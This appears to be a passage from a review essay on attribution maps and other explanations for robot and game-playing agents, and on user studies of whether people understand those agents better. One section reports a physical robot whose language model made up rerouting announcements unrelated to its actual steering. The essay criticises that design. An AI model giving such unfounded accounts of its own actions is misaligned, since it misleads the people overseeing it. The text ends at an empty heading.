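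Even with the right image, the engineer has to choose which movement to explain. With one version of the policy that Li and colleagues tested, the arm barely moved during the first steps of each chunk, so a map of the first movement would explain almost nothing a person saw it do. The previous chunk can also affect the next one. RTC, one of the control methods Li and colleagues tested, fits each new chunk to the overlapping part of the old one to keep the motion smooth.

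*DREAM-Chunk* (2026) suggests a useful comparison between the movement the robot carries out and the one the policy would produce from a new image. If the two differ, the plan is out of date, and an attribution map of the current image would poorly explain what the robot is doing.

### Small changes that grow

Suppose a robot hand is between two identical cups, 30 cm to its left and right, and moves towards whichever is nearer. Let $x$ be its distance in centimetres to the right of the midpoint. At each step,

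$$x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t$$

until it reaches a cup. Starting from $x = 1$, it reaches the right-hand cup after nine steps. If an altered image shifts the first movement 2 cm to the left, the hand ends up at -0.5 instead of 1.5 and goes on to the left-hand cup. If an altered image shifts the movement from 17 cm by 10 cm to the left, the hand still reaches the right-hand cup. A score based on the next movement makes the later image five times as important, but only the earlier one affects which cup the robot takes.

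*IMPACT-VLA* measures this kind of effect by repeating the task in simulation, and scores the inputs in each phase of a successful run. A new phase starts where the movements change markedly, but only at a point where the policy plans a new chunk of actions, because the input can't be changed partway through a chunk. The four inputs in each phase are an outside camera, a wrist camera, the state of the robot's body, and the instruction.

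The method then replaces some of these inputs during chosen phases, for example with an average image or an empty instruction. The simulated robot restarts from the same position and receives new observations as it goes, so a mistake can change everything it sees afterwards. The score for an input in a given phase is its Shapley value, with the task's success as the output. A task with five phases has 20 scores. The method estimates them from 128 random orders, which takes 2,688 runs instead of about a million to cover every combination.

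To check the ranking, the researchers replaced up to five of the highest-ranked inputs at a time and measured how much success fell. *IMPACT-VLA* scored 0.810 (higher is better), compared with 0.670 for a ranking based on the immediate change in movement and 0.278 for a random one. A simpler method, which replaced one input in one phase at a time and reran the task, scored 0.780, not clearly worse than the full method. Most of the benefit on this test therefore seems to come from following the task to its end.

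The full method did better on a harder test that kept only the highest-ranked inputs, but it scored just 0.104. A few inputs were rarely enough to complete the task, even when they were the right ones.

The reruns also show that one input can compensate for the loss of another. When a later input partly duplicated an earlier one, it raised the success rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points, or 8.2 points if the earlier one was missing. In a smaller set of such pairs, replacing the earlier input moved the hand an average of 2.4 cm off its original path at first and 10.5 cm later. The later input often still helped the robot complete the task without returning the hand to that path, so a large change in movement is not a reliable sign of failure.

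To investigate why the arm took the wrong cup, an engineer using *IMPACT-VLA* would need a successful run to start from, and couldn't tell which cup mattered because the method scores whole cameras. The method could still show that the instruction mattered only at the start of a task, which a map of one image could not. The engineer could use the reruns to find the important phase, then move individual objects during that phase.

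### What these methods offer a reader

The stage-aware maps let a reader connect a movement to a word and to an image the robot saw earlier. *MAEA* roughly divides credit among the inputs, and *IMPACT-VLA* shows when each input matters. A single-frame map leaves out all of this information, but including it gives people more to interpret. For example, a navigation decision that uses eight images comes with eight maps and a score for every word.

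None of these three methods was tested on people. Their evaluations use masking, overlap with objects, or task success, and Grant and colleagues also judge their injections by what the robots do. It is unknown whether an engineer who saw the stage-aware maps would identify the cause of a wrong turn more often than one who saw only the current image.

Earlier work with people gives some reason to include history. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), people without robotics expertise were better at identifying a failure and its solution when a written explanation described both the surroundings and the robot's past successful actions. This was especially important for internal errors, which left no visible sign in the scene. But a sentence about the robot's past actions is much easier to follow than a row of heat maps, and even the written explanations did not help everyone.

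## What people can predict and describe after seeing maps

In a typical experiment on attribution maps, participants watch an agent play a simple video game and look at maps of some of its decisions. They then predict its next move, describe how it decides, or work out which goal its training rewarded. Participants who saw maps have seldom done clearly better than those who didn't. None of the agents in the experiments below was a physical robot, and most played Ms. Pac-Man.

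### Predicting Ms. Pac-Man's next turn

In 2018, Iyer and colleagues gave 40 people two tasks based on their object maps. In the matching task, participants twice watched a five-second clip that ended just after Ms. Pac-Man made an important turn. They then saw three maps and judged whether these belonged to the clip. In half of the 20 trials, the maps came from another clip in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not tell the answer from her position alone.

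Participants were right in 61.0% of the trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, which suggests that people get better at reading these maps with practice. Iyer and colleagues also pooled the answers of 40 people. When a matching trial and a non-matching trial were compared at random, more people had said "match" to the matching one about 81% of the time. Pooling partly cancels out individual errors, so an engineer reading a map alone would be closer to the 61%.

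Matching a map to a clip doesn't require knowing why the agent turned, so the prediction task was harder. The clip stopped just before a turn. Half the participants saw three ordinary screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw object maps of the same frames. Predictions were right 58.0% of the time with maps and 56.5% with screenshots. With 20 people in each group, the true effect of the maps could plausibly range from a 6-point drop in accuracy to a 9-point gain.

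The maps here replaced the screenshots instead of adding to them. People with maps could not easily identify the objects or see the surrounding maze, but they could see which objects raised or lowered the agent's expected reward. Iyer and colleagues take the equal scores as a sign that both kinds of picture are valuable. But neither kind may have mattered much, since everyone had just watched the clip.

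Results varied widely between trials, which the averages don't show. People predicted better with maps in two of the ten trials and better with screenshots in one. In one trial where maps helped, Ms. Pac-Man was heading down, with a cherry to her left and pellets below. Of the people with screenshots, 75% expected her to go left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. Of the people with maps, 60% expected her to keep going down towards the pellets, which she did. The map was useful because the agent was about to do something that a human player probably wouldn't. But someone watching an agent doesn't know in advance which of its decisions will be like this.

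### Describing how an agent decides

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, added explanations to the ordinary view of a game. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course, and built a small strategy game for them. At every turn, the agent must attack one of the four quadrants of a map. It gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when it or its allies do.

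One group saw only the game, one also saw attribution maps, one saw reward bars and one saw both. Reward bars split up a Q-value, the total reward that the agent expects from an action. This agent learned a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and added them up:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each bar shows one $Q_c$. A person can compare the bars for two quadrants to see what the agent expects to gain or lose by attacking one instead of the other. The maps show how much a bar changes when the software alters an object, for example by removing a tank, turning an ally into an enemy or changing its health by 30%. They therefore measure an object's influence on the expected reward, not on the choice of quadrant.

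Participants went through 14 decisions and then described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers gave each description 25% for each of four basic points, then added a little for further insights and subtracted a little for errors. People who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group, who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Seeing only one of the explanations did not significantly improve people's descriptions compared with the control group's.

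To separate the effects of maps and reward bars, Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not (p = 0.012), and everyone who had seen maps with everyone who had not (p = 0.086). Some of the people who had seen maps had also seen reward bars, so the second comparison doesn't show what maps do alone. Seeing maps accounts for about 2.4% of the variation in scores and seeing reward bars for about 5%, as calculated from the test statistics.

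The two explanations may also have drawn attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight people who spotted a flaw in the agent's estimates had also seen them. The agent predicted penalties for harming allies even when it attacked an enemy, an error it learned in training, when it sometimes attacked allies at random. No map of the input would show this flaw directly, because the flaw is in the outcomes the agent predicts, not in which objects it responds to.

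Of the 15 participants who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen maps. But about half of all participants had seen maps, so even if maps made no difference, 10 or more of the 15 would have seen them about 15% of the time.

### When more explanation made predictions worse

Before each of the 14 decisions, participants also predicted which object the agent would attack. They saw the explanation and the agent's action only afterwards, so the predictions test whether people could apply what they learned from earlier maps to a new situation, not whether they could tell from a map what the agent was about to do. This order makes sense because a map of the chosen action might reveal the answer, but it also makes the task harder. Predictions did not improve over the session in any group.

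When the agent made decisions that people found counterintuitive, every group predicted them correctly 25% of the time or less, no better than guessing among four quadrants. At one point, 77% of participants expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, often because it was weak or threatened an ally, but the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere. At another point, it chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind. Everyone who had seen only reward bars got this wrong, but some people who had seen both maps and reward bars got it right. One of them reasoned that the agent would consider its own health as well as the points, which hints that the maps had taught them something.

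For other decisions, explanations were unnecessary or even harmful. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group, which saw no explanations, predicted correctly. On three others, the control group did best and the people who saw both explanations did worst. A control participant got one of these three right by simply expecting the agent to attack the enemy with the least health. A participant who saw both explanations got it wrong after trying to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthy enemies.

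The number of bars and maps could easily confuse people. With six types of reward and four quadrants, there are 24 bars for each decision. Five kinds of map for each bar would make 120 maps, although participants did not have to look at all of them. At every decision, seeing both explanations added more time than the maps alone and the bars alone added combined. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though they had eight minutes for most decisions.

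Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the same experiment and added participants' ratings of their mental workload. They report that the combined explanation took a disproportionate amount of effort. So the people who described the agent best at the end were also the most overloaded during the task, and they sometimes made the worst predictions. That may be acceptable for an engineer studying a log, but it would not be for someone who has a few seconds to decide whether to stop a robot.

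### Adding maps to clips of the agent

A person who wants to understand an agent also has to decide which moments to look at. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested how much this choice matters compared with adding maps. They trained three Pac-Man agents, one rewarded by the normal game score, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one given an extra penalty for being eaten by a ghost.

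The researchers recruited 133 people online and showed them five short clips of each agent. Half the participants saw clips that the software had picked at random from the agent's play. The others saw important moments, chosen by a method called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It looks for varied moments in which the choice of action matters a lot, as measured by

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \text{second-highest}_a\, Q(s,a)$$

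Within each half, some participants saw the plain clips and others saw the clips with attribution maps overlaid in green. The maps came from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that highlights only the most relevant parts of the screen.

Participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and described the strategy in writing. They also saw the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play for them, earning a bonus if it had the higher score.

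| Clips shown | Average score for picking objects | Correct choice between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people clips of important moments, rather than random clips, clearly helped them pick the right objects. Adding maps had no significant benefit on any measure, though two results were marginally in their favour. Maps improved the choice between agents when the clips were random (p = 0.062) and the written descriptions when the clips showed important moments (p = 0.088). But Huber and colleagues ran nine tests of the maps' effect, and about one in ten such tests would give a p-value below 0.1 even if the maps did nothing.

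One of the nine results points the other way. When people saw random clips, adding maps halved their score for picking objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965. A test for harm would have given roughly 0.035, so this experiment provides about as much evidence that maps can mislead people as that they can help.

Participants may have largely ignored the maps. In the groups that had them, fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting, and some people complained that it was hard to see or not useful. Highlights spread over the screen meant that an agent had not yet learned what was important, but some people in pilot studies thought such an agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information.

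People who knew more about AI seemed to benefit more from the maps. Among those who had taken an AI course or done AI research, people who saw important clips with maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of three, and people who saw important clips alone averaged 1.6. Each of these groups had only four or five people, so the result is little more than a reason to run another study.

The scoring may also have penalized participants who correctly read a faithful map. For the agent rewarded for power pills, participants gained a point for picking power pills or Pac-Man and lost one for picking anything else. But that agent may have relied mostly on other parts of the screen to reach the pills. Huber and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that their agents did not attend directly to their goals. The maps did lead more participants to write that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man,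 which seems to have been true.

### Helping a chess player

Puri and colleagues, who developed SARFA, got a more encouraging result. Chess players who saw SARFA maps solved more chess puzzles than those who saw no map.

Solving a chess puzzle is a different task from understanding the program that produced the map. A puzzle has a best move, and a strong program usually finds it, so a map that highlights the pieces involved in that move works as a hint. The solver can use the hint without learning anything about how the program chooses its moves, and a map drawn by a grandmaster might work even better.

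When the program makes a mistake, predicting its move and solving the position have different answers. Suppose it overlooks a threat from a knight and loses its queen. A faithful map would leave the knight blank, which would help a programmer find the fault but mislead a player trying to solve the position. A test of whether players understand the program would have to include positions in which it errs and ask players to predict its move.

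A robot version of the chess experiment would show people a map of a skilled robot's decision and test whether they then do the task better. This could help train people, but an engineer trying to find out why a robot arm takes the wrong cup needs the other kind of test.

### Working out what an agent is trying to achieve

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision and chose among the four goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

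Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of the agent playing from a similar situation in its training
- a description and chart of the rewards that the agent expected over the next 40 steps
- a sentence stating the agent's next action
- a SARFA map.

People were right 53.0% of the time with the videos, 34.9% with the reward forecasts, 28.7% with the next action and 22.5% with SARFA. The last figure comes from 91 correct answers out of 400. If everyone had guessed, the number correct would average 100, with a standard deviation of

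$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 8.7$$

So 91 is about one standard deviation below the average expected from guessing. Guessing would produce 91 or fewer about one time in six, so this result isn't enough to conclude that SARFA maps made people do worse than chance. But the experiment was large enough to rule out much of a benefit, since the true accuracy is unlikely to be above about 27%.

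The individual results with SARFA also look like guessing. If 100 people guess four times each, about 68 of them will get at least one answer right and about five will get three or four right. The actual numbers were 67 and 5 with SARFA, and 91 and 44 with the videos.

With SARFA, people's most common answer was wrong for every goal. They most often mistook eating dots for eating energy pills and ghosts; eating energy pills and ghosts for surviving; surviving for eating energy pills and ghosts; and losing a life for eating dots. Towers and colleagues think the network uses different parts of the screen for a given goal than people expect, so people consistently infer the wrong goal from the map. This fits the theory of Yang and colleagues that people compare a map with the one they would have drawn themselves.

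However, the fact that the most common answer was wrong for all four goals is not strong evidence that people consistently misread the maps. If people guessed at random, the most common answer for each goal would be wrong about three times in four, and all four would be wrong about 32% of the time. The best evidence comes from the agent trained to lose lives, for which 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots". Random guessing would rarely give a count that high for any one answer, but this was the most striking of 16 such counts, and a high count is more likely to occur by chance somewhere among 16 than in a single one.

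People's expectations affected their answers when they saw only the agent's next action. They chose "survive" 144 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times, although each was correct 100 times. This preference for "survive" probably explains part of the 46.5% accuracy for the surviving agent. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots. An engineer may make a similar mistake with a robot whose training rewarded something nobody intended.

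A map of a single decision may be an unfair test of whether people can identify an agent's goal, because at many points in the game all four agents might turn the same way for different reasons. A video shows several decisions in a row, and someone who watches Ms. Pac-Man run straight at a ghost hardly needs an explanation to guess that the agent is trying to lose a life. The reward forecasts also made that goal easier to identify, because they were negative only for the agent that was trying to lose lives. With the forecasts, people identified that goal 50.5% of the time, but did little better than chance on the other three.

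I think a fairer test would show everyone the same video and add maps for half of them. Huber and colleagues did roughly this in 2021, and the maps did not clearly help there either. The objection also doesn't justify using single maps in practice. If one map can't show what an agent is trying to achieve, an engineer with only one map shouldn't draw conclusions about the agent's goal.

### Confident answers that were wrong

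Towers and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. The table combines "confident" with "very confident", and "unconfident" with "very unconfident".

| Explanation | Share of answers given with confidence | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy when unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 68% | 57% | 38% |
| Forecast of rewards | 45% | 37% | 35% |
| Next action in words | 55% | 28% | 33% |
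| SARFA map | 47% | 24% | 18% |

With SARFA, people were confident in nearly half of their answers, but three quarters of those confident answers were wrong, which is no better than guessing. Unconfident answers were right even less often. With videos, more confident people were usually more accurate. When people saw only the next action, "very confident" answers were right just 20.8% of the time.

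People's ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to which ones helped them answer correctly. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding at 3.56 for the videos and 3.50 for the sentence about the next action, even though the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The reward forecasts got the lowest rating, 3.01, but led to the second-highest accuracy. A company that asked its engineers which explanation they understood best could easily choose one that doesn't help them.

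These results call for some caution because several participants said the task or the explanations had confused them, and there were no attention checks after the initial comprehension questions. Four questions per explanation are also too few to judge any one person's understanding. But these problems don't explain why confused or inattentive people would report so much confidence. Overconfidence is especially worrying with a robot, because someone who feels sure may retrain the policy on the wrong data or let the arm carry on instead of running another test.

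### Showing what would change the decision

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested altered images instead of maps. They trained a network to change a Pac-Man screen slightly, for example by removing a ghost, so that the agent would choose a different action. Participants who saw these counterfactual images were better at picking the object that mattered most to each of three agents, scoring 1.65 out of 3 on average, compared with 0.8 for people who saw only the original screens. They did better even though the altered screens led the agent to the intended action only about half the time. The images did not help people choose the right agent for a task, and people were no more satisfied with them than with plain screens. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people who saw the counterfactual images and none of the 30 in the control group, so the people left in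 the first group may have been more attentive. No group saw attribution maps. The paper compares its score with that of the map users in the 2021 experiment, but that experiment used videos and awarded points differently, so the comparison doesn't show that counterfactual images are better than maps.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea to explain failures. Its agents made coffee in a simple simulated world, and failed because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed something. The 70 participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw generated pictures of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. Those 37 found the cause 64.9% of the time, compared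 with 26.5% for the others. They took no longer and reported less mental effort. The effect was much larger than in any study of maps in this section. But the researchers had deliberately trained the agents to cope with only one fixed layout, so the generated pictures largely showed that layout, and participants could find the cause by spotting the difference. A picture of the original layout might have worked just as well. A robot trained in many kitchens would have no single layout to show. The experiment also did not include attribution maps for comparison.

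### Why the results are mixed

Part of the explanation is that researchers asked people about things that maps don't show. People who saw maps were somewhat better at noticing what information an agent used, such as the area around Pac-Man. But they had to infer the agent's next move or goal, and for that they had to rely on their own ideas about how to play the game.

Those ideas are often good, which makes the benefit of a map hard to detect. Suppose that without maps, people correctly predict 80% of an agent's ordinary decisions and 20% of its odd ones. Suppose also that maps raise their accuracy on the odd decisions to 50%, but distract them on the ordinary ones and lower their accuracy there to 70%. If three quarters of the decisions are ordinary, average accuracy is 65% with or without maps. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that maps do nothing, although they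 would be quite valuable to someone investigating a strange decision. Differences between trials in the experiments by Iyer and Anderson suggest that something like this may have happened, but those researchers found the patterns after the fact and in only a few decisions.

Most participants were also new to these maps and had only a short tutorial. Participants improved during Iyer's matching task, and people with AI experience scored better in 2021, which both suggest that training could help. An engineer who reads maps of the same robot every day might learn what the highlights usually mean. Nobody in these studies had that opportunity, so the results apply more to a first encounter with maps than to regular use.

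Finally, it is difficult to tell whether wrong answers came from participants misreading the maps or from errors in the maps. If a map highlights the wrong ghost, a participant who reads it perfectly will still give the wrong answer. The studies used different attribution methods, and the agents had learned in ways that nobody fully understood, so the researchers could not check the maps against a known correct answer. Researchers can make this check if they build an agent to rely on a particular cue, as Greydanus and colleagues did with an overfitted Breakout agent.

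## Studies with robots, and how the map is displayed

Experiments that show people attribution scores for a robot are rare. In a 2025 experiment, 24 people in virtual reality watched a simulated wheeled robot drive among objects. The robot had learned by reinforcement learning to navigate using 15 distance readings from a laser scanner and information about its goal. Its policy set its forward speed and turning rate. Objects glowed according to how strongly they influenced the forward speed.

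When the map is shown as a glow on objects, people don't need to know where each numbered reading points. They can see that a chair is glowing, but the software has to simplify the attribution scores a lot to produce the glow.

### From 15 gradients to a glow

The software started from gradients, which measure how much the forward speed would change if a distance reading changed slightly. It simplified them in four steps:

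1. It kept only the distance readings and the forward speed, leaving out the goal and the turning rate.
2. It dropped the signs of the gradients.
3. It rescaled the scores in each frame to run from 0 to 1.
4. It gave each object the highest score of any reading that fell on it.

The first step can hide the reason for a turn. If the robot swerves around a shelf without slowing down, the shelf stays dark on the map even though it caused the swerve. If the robot then turns towards its goal, no object caused that turn, but some object will almost certainly appear at full brightness, because rescaling sets the highest score in every frame to 1.

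If the map doesn't show whether attributions are positive or negative, people can't tell from it whether an approaching object makes the robot slow down or speed up. A person stepping in front of the robot and a trolley coming up behind it could appear equally bright, even if the robot brakes for the person and accelerates away from the trolley.

Rescaling is the most misleading step when nothing nearby matters much. In a frame where the lowest score is 0, the brightness of object $o$ is

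$$B(o) = \frac{\max_{i \in o} \left|\partial v / \partial d_i\right|}{\max_j \left|\partial v / \partial d_j\right|}$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $d_i$ is a distance reading, and $i \in o$ means that reading $i$ falls on the object. The table gives made-up gradients for two places, in metres per second for each metre of distance.

| Object | Gradient in a narrow passage | Glow | Gradient in an open hall | Glow |
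|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.6 | 1 | 0.006 | 1 |
| Plant | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the passage, moving the chair 10 cm closer slows the robot by 6 cm/s. In the hall, the same move slows it by 0.6 mm/s, which nobody would notice, but the two displays look identical. An object can also dim while its influence doesn't change. If the plant's gradient stays at 0.3 and the chair's rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the plant's glow falls from 1 to 0.5.

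The last step favours an object with one high gradient over an object with many moderate ones. Suppose six laser beams hit a cabinet, each with a gradient of 0.2, and one beam hits a pole, with a gradient of 0.3. The pole glows brighter. But moving the cabinet 10 cm closer shortens all six readings and slows the robot by about 12 cm/s, while moving the pole the same distance slows it by 3 cm/s. Adding up the signed gradients for each object would rank the two correctly here.

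Designers could fix most of these problems. One fixed scale for all frames would correctly leave the open hall dark. Two colours could separate objects that slow the robot from objects that speed it up, and a second display could cover turning. But each addition gives people more to learn, and on a fixed scale a few very high scores would make every ordinary frame look dim.

### What the ranking task measured

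The participants ranked the objects in each scene by their importance to the robot, using four displays which combined the glow with a picture of the robot's laser rays. Agreement with the correct ranking rose from 0.42 without the glow to 0.52 with it, where 1 is a perfect match.

However, the correct ranking came from the attribution scores, so the glow showed people the answer and the experiment tested whether they could read it. If a bug replaced the gradients with random numbers, the software would paint the objects with a random glow and mark people's rankings against the same numbers. People who read the glow well would still score higher than people who had no glow, even though the display contained nothing about the robot. An independent check would require moving the objects and recording what the robot does.

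The task also could not detect the harm done by rescaling, because rescaling does not change the ranking of objects within a frame. In the open hall, a person could rank the chair, the plant and the wall correctly and still wrongly believe that the chair was holding the robot back.

The result is useful because people must be able to read a display before it can teach them anything. But the average was only 0.52, when someone who simply copied the order of brightness should have come close to 1. The glow changes as the robot moves, so people may have struggled to remember it, or they may have mixed it with their own ideas about what a robot should avoid, which had already got them to 0.42.

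The glow did not significantly change how much people trusted the robot. Showing the laser rays alone increased people's feeling that they understood the robot as much as the glow did, but did not significantly improve their rankings. The rays show what the robot can detect, not how much each reading matters. Someone wondering whether the robot has detected a low table would learn more from the rays than from the glow. But people's feeling that they understand the robot is evidently a poor measure of whether they know what the display shows about it, as it was for people who saw maps of game-playing agents.

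### Where the display goes

Researchers have found a similar gap with a simpler display. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang and Phatak, 2025) compared several ways of showing people a robot's field of view. People judged it most accurately when the indicator appeared in the space where the task took place, though they took longer to interpret it. Deepening the robot's eye sockets, which can also be done on the physical robot, improved accuracy too. People were confident with every indicator, so their confidence would have given a designer little reason to prefer one over another.

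This experiment avoids the circularity of the ranking task because the right answer doesn't come from the display. Whether a robot can see an object depends on its cameras and where they point. The result also somewhat supports putting the glow on the objects instead of on a separate chart, although a field of view is much easier to draw than an object's influence on a policy.

Some people may not need attributions. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone display that overlays a robot's goal, planned route and safety zone on the real scene, and reports that it helps people predict what the robot will do. For a nurse who wants to get past a robot in a corridor, seeing the planned route is more useful than an attribution map that highlights a trolley. However, a drawn route doesn't explain why the robot chose it, and some robots have no planned route to draw because their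 policy outputs only the next speed and turning rate.

Improving how the map is displayed may also help less than designers hope. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, found that features of the explanation had surprisingly little effect on people's performance, while the AI system's accuracy had a strong effect. The review isn't about robots, and the effects it found depended heavily on what researchers compared. Still, its findings are a reason to doubt that a new colour scale would have raised 0.52 close to 1.

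### A heat map on a physical robot

There is even less evidence from physical robots. Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025), in *Trust Through Transparency*, equipped a small mobile robot with a screen and a speaker. One program captioned the camera image, and another used Grad-CAM to draw a heat map over it. A language model then turned the caption and a summary of the heat map into a sentence, which the robot spoke aloud. Thirty students and faculty members watched the robot and filled in a survey. In it, 73.3% agreed that the explanations had helped them understand the robot's decisions, 6.7% disagreed, and two thirds said that the explanations had increased their trust.

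The explanations probably did not contain the robot's reasons. The programs that produced them were separate from the software that steered the robot. The language model received the caption and the heat-map summary, but no route or speed. It was instructed to end each sentence with "a random suitable rerouting phrase", so the robot could announce a detour that it wasn't making. The system also produced explanations while the robot was under manual control and had no navigation decisions of its own to explain. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that in this kind of design, where the language model lacks the robot's logs, it may produce plausible answers that have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour.

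The explanations were slow as well. The summary appeared an average of about 20 seconds after the explanation software was started, with delays ranging from 6 to 51 seconds. An autonomous run with explanations lasted 22.6 seconds on average. Sotomi and colleagues expect faster hardware to cut the delay to under five seconds, but that would not connect the words in the summary to the robot's steering.

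This is the only human study discussed here that used a heat map with a physical robot, and it measured only people's opinions. Nobody had to predict the robot's path, find a fault or decide whether to intervene. The survey shows that people like a robot that talks about what it sees, but they would probably have liked it just as much if the heat map had been wrong.

### Robot arms that people watched

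In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people stood at a table facing a physical robot, asked it to carry out actions, and said "stop" if they noticed it making a mistake. In one version, the robot's eyes displayed the region of the scene it was attending to. People caught errors earlier with this display and felt more aware of what the robot was processing, although nobody had told them what the eyes were for.

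What counts as an error doesn't depend on what the eyes display, so this is better evidence of a practical benefit than a survey or the ranking task. However, the eyes showed only a region that the robot was attending to, whereas an attribution map would score how much each part of the image influenced an action. If someone asks for their own cup and the eyes show the other one, they can stop the arm before it gets there, but they won't know whether the robot confused the two cups or ignored the instruction.

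People may also trust a display that comes from a different part of the robot than the one that makes it succeed. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *A tale of two explanations*, using a robot that opened medicine bottles, some with safety caps. The robot had a planner that represented the action sequences that open a bottle, such as pushing, twisting and pulling the cap, and a neural network that predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. Both had learned from human demonstrations.

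The researchers showed 150 people videos of one successful and one failed attempt. One group saw only the videos. Each of the other four groups also saw a different explanation, which was either the planner's steps as they unfolded, a picture of the gripper that turned red where the force was high, both, or a written summary at the end. People rated how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle, then watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

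| Explanation | Trust, compared with video only | Predictions, compared with video only |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's steps | Higher (p = 0.027) | Better (p = 0.004) |
| Forces on the gripper | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Steps and forces | Higher (p = 0.019) | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Written summary | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.036) |

The robot opened significantly fewer bottles with only one of the components than with both. On the most difficult bottle from the demonstrations, which required pinching the lid at specific points, the force network did better than the planner. Even so, seeing the forces did not make people trust the robot more. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that foster the most trust are not necessarily those that contribute most to performance.

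The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Across all five bottles, the planner and the force network did about equally well on their own (p = 0.72), and on new bottles the force network's performance fell considerably while the planner's held up. The researchers also found no significant difference when they directly compared people who saw the steps with people who saw the forces. But the general point doesn't depend much on these numbers, because a robot's most important component isn't necessarily the easiest one to explain. If the arm fails because it presses too weakly, a list reading "push, twist, pull" still looks sensible, and an engineer would need the force display to find the fault.

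Like the laser rays, the force picture showed what the robot sensed but not how much each reading influenced the next action, so it was not an attribution map either. It is also unsurprising that people who saw the planner's steps made better predictions, since those steps listed the actions they later had to predict.

Higher trust is not obviously a good outcome here, because everyone had just watched the robot fail in one of two attempts. It may also be temporary, since Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that the effect of explanations on trust faded after people had seen several trials. Participants' survey answers did not reflect changes in their trust, which showed up only when they supervised the robot while doing a second task. A survey after two videos would miss both the fading and these unreported changes.

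Newer work on robot arms often uses attention maps without testing them on people. *Lift, See, Act* (2026) trains a model to focus on human hands and the objects they hold, then shows that the model's attention in robot scenes falls on the gripper and the objects it handles.

### Cars and drones

Maps for driving systems have even more to display. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the planned path of a driving model that uses seven camera views, so each decision produces seven maps. The paper compares two versions of the model. One version's attributions tend to be more concentrated, with less on the sky, buildings and vegetation. In one view, its map also highlights a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, at the front left of the car, who is less apparent in the other version's map. *TuringPAI* says this may indicate an additional cue for the planned path.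 Removing the road user from the scene and planning again would show whether their presence affects the path.

Some researchers try to make the maps more readable by changing the model. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) reported that a driving model's activation maps could be "far from human-readable" even if the model drove perfectly. It therefore guided the model's attention during training towards vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs, lane marks and road borders. This may change what the model uses, which would be better than changing only how the map looks. But such training is expected to produce maps that highlight pedestrians and lane marks, so these maps are weak evidence that the model uses those features to drive.

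*AEGIS* (2025) similarly guides simulated driving agents with a model of where people look, and treats agents whose attention maps resemble human attention as more understandable. People also ranked three driving videos by how confident they felt about the car's safety and reliability. These rankings help assess the driving, but they don't show whether a person who saw the maps could tell why the car braked.

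For drones, the reader of the map is often the researcher who made it. In *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* (2025), researchers trained a simulated drone to navigate by optical flow, the apparent motion of the scene across its view, and used attribution maps to examine which parts of the flow it relied on. They then used the maps to suggest how real bees might navigate. This adds another uncertain step, because a drone and a bee could fly the same path using different parts of the view.

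*Explaining autonomous drones* describes a project that involved users more directly, by having them choose which of two AI-controlled drones was better for delivering supplies in the mountains. They were given explanations in several forms, none of which were attribution maps. The task could still suit maps well, because one drone can be better for the mission regardless of what the explanation highlights.

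### What novices and engineers need

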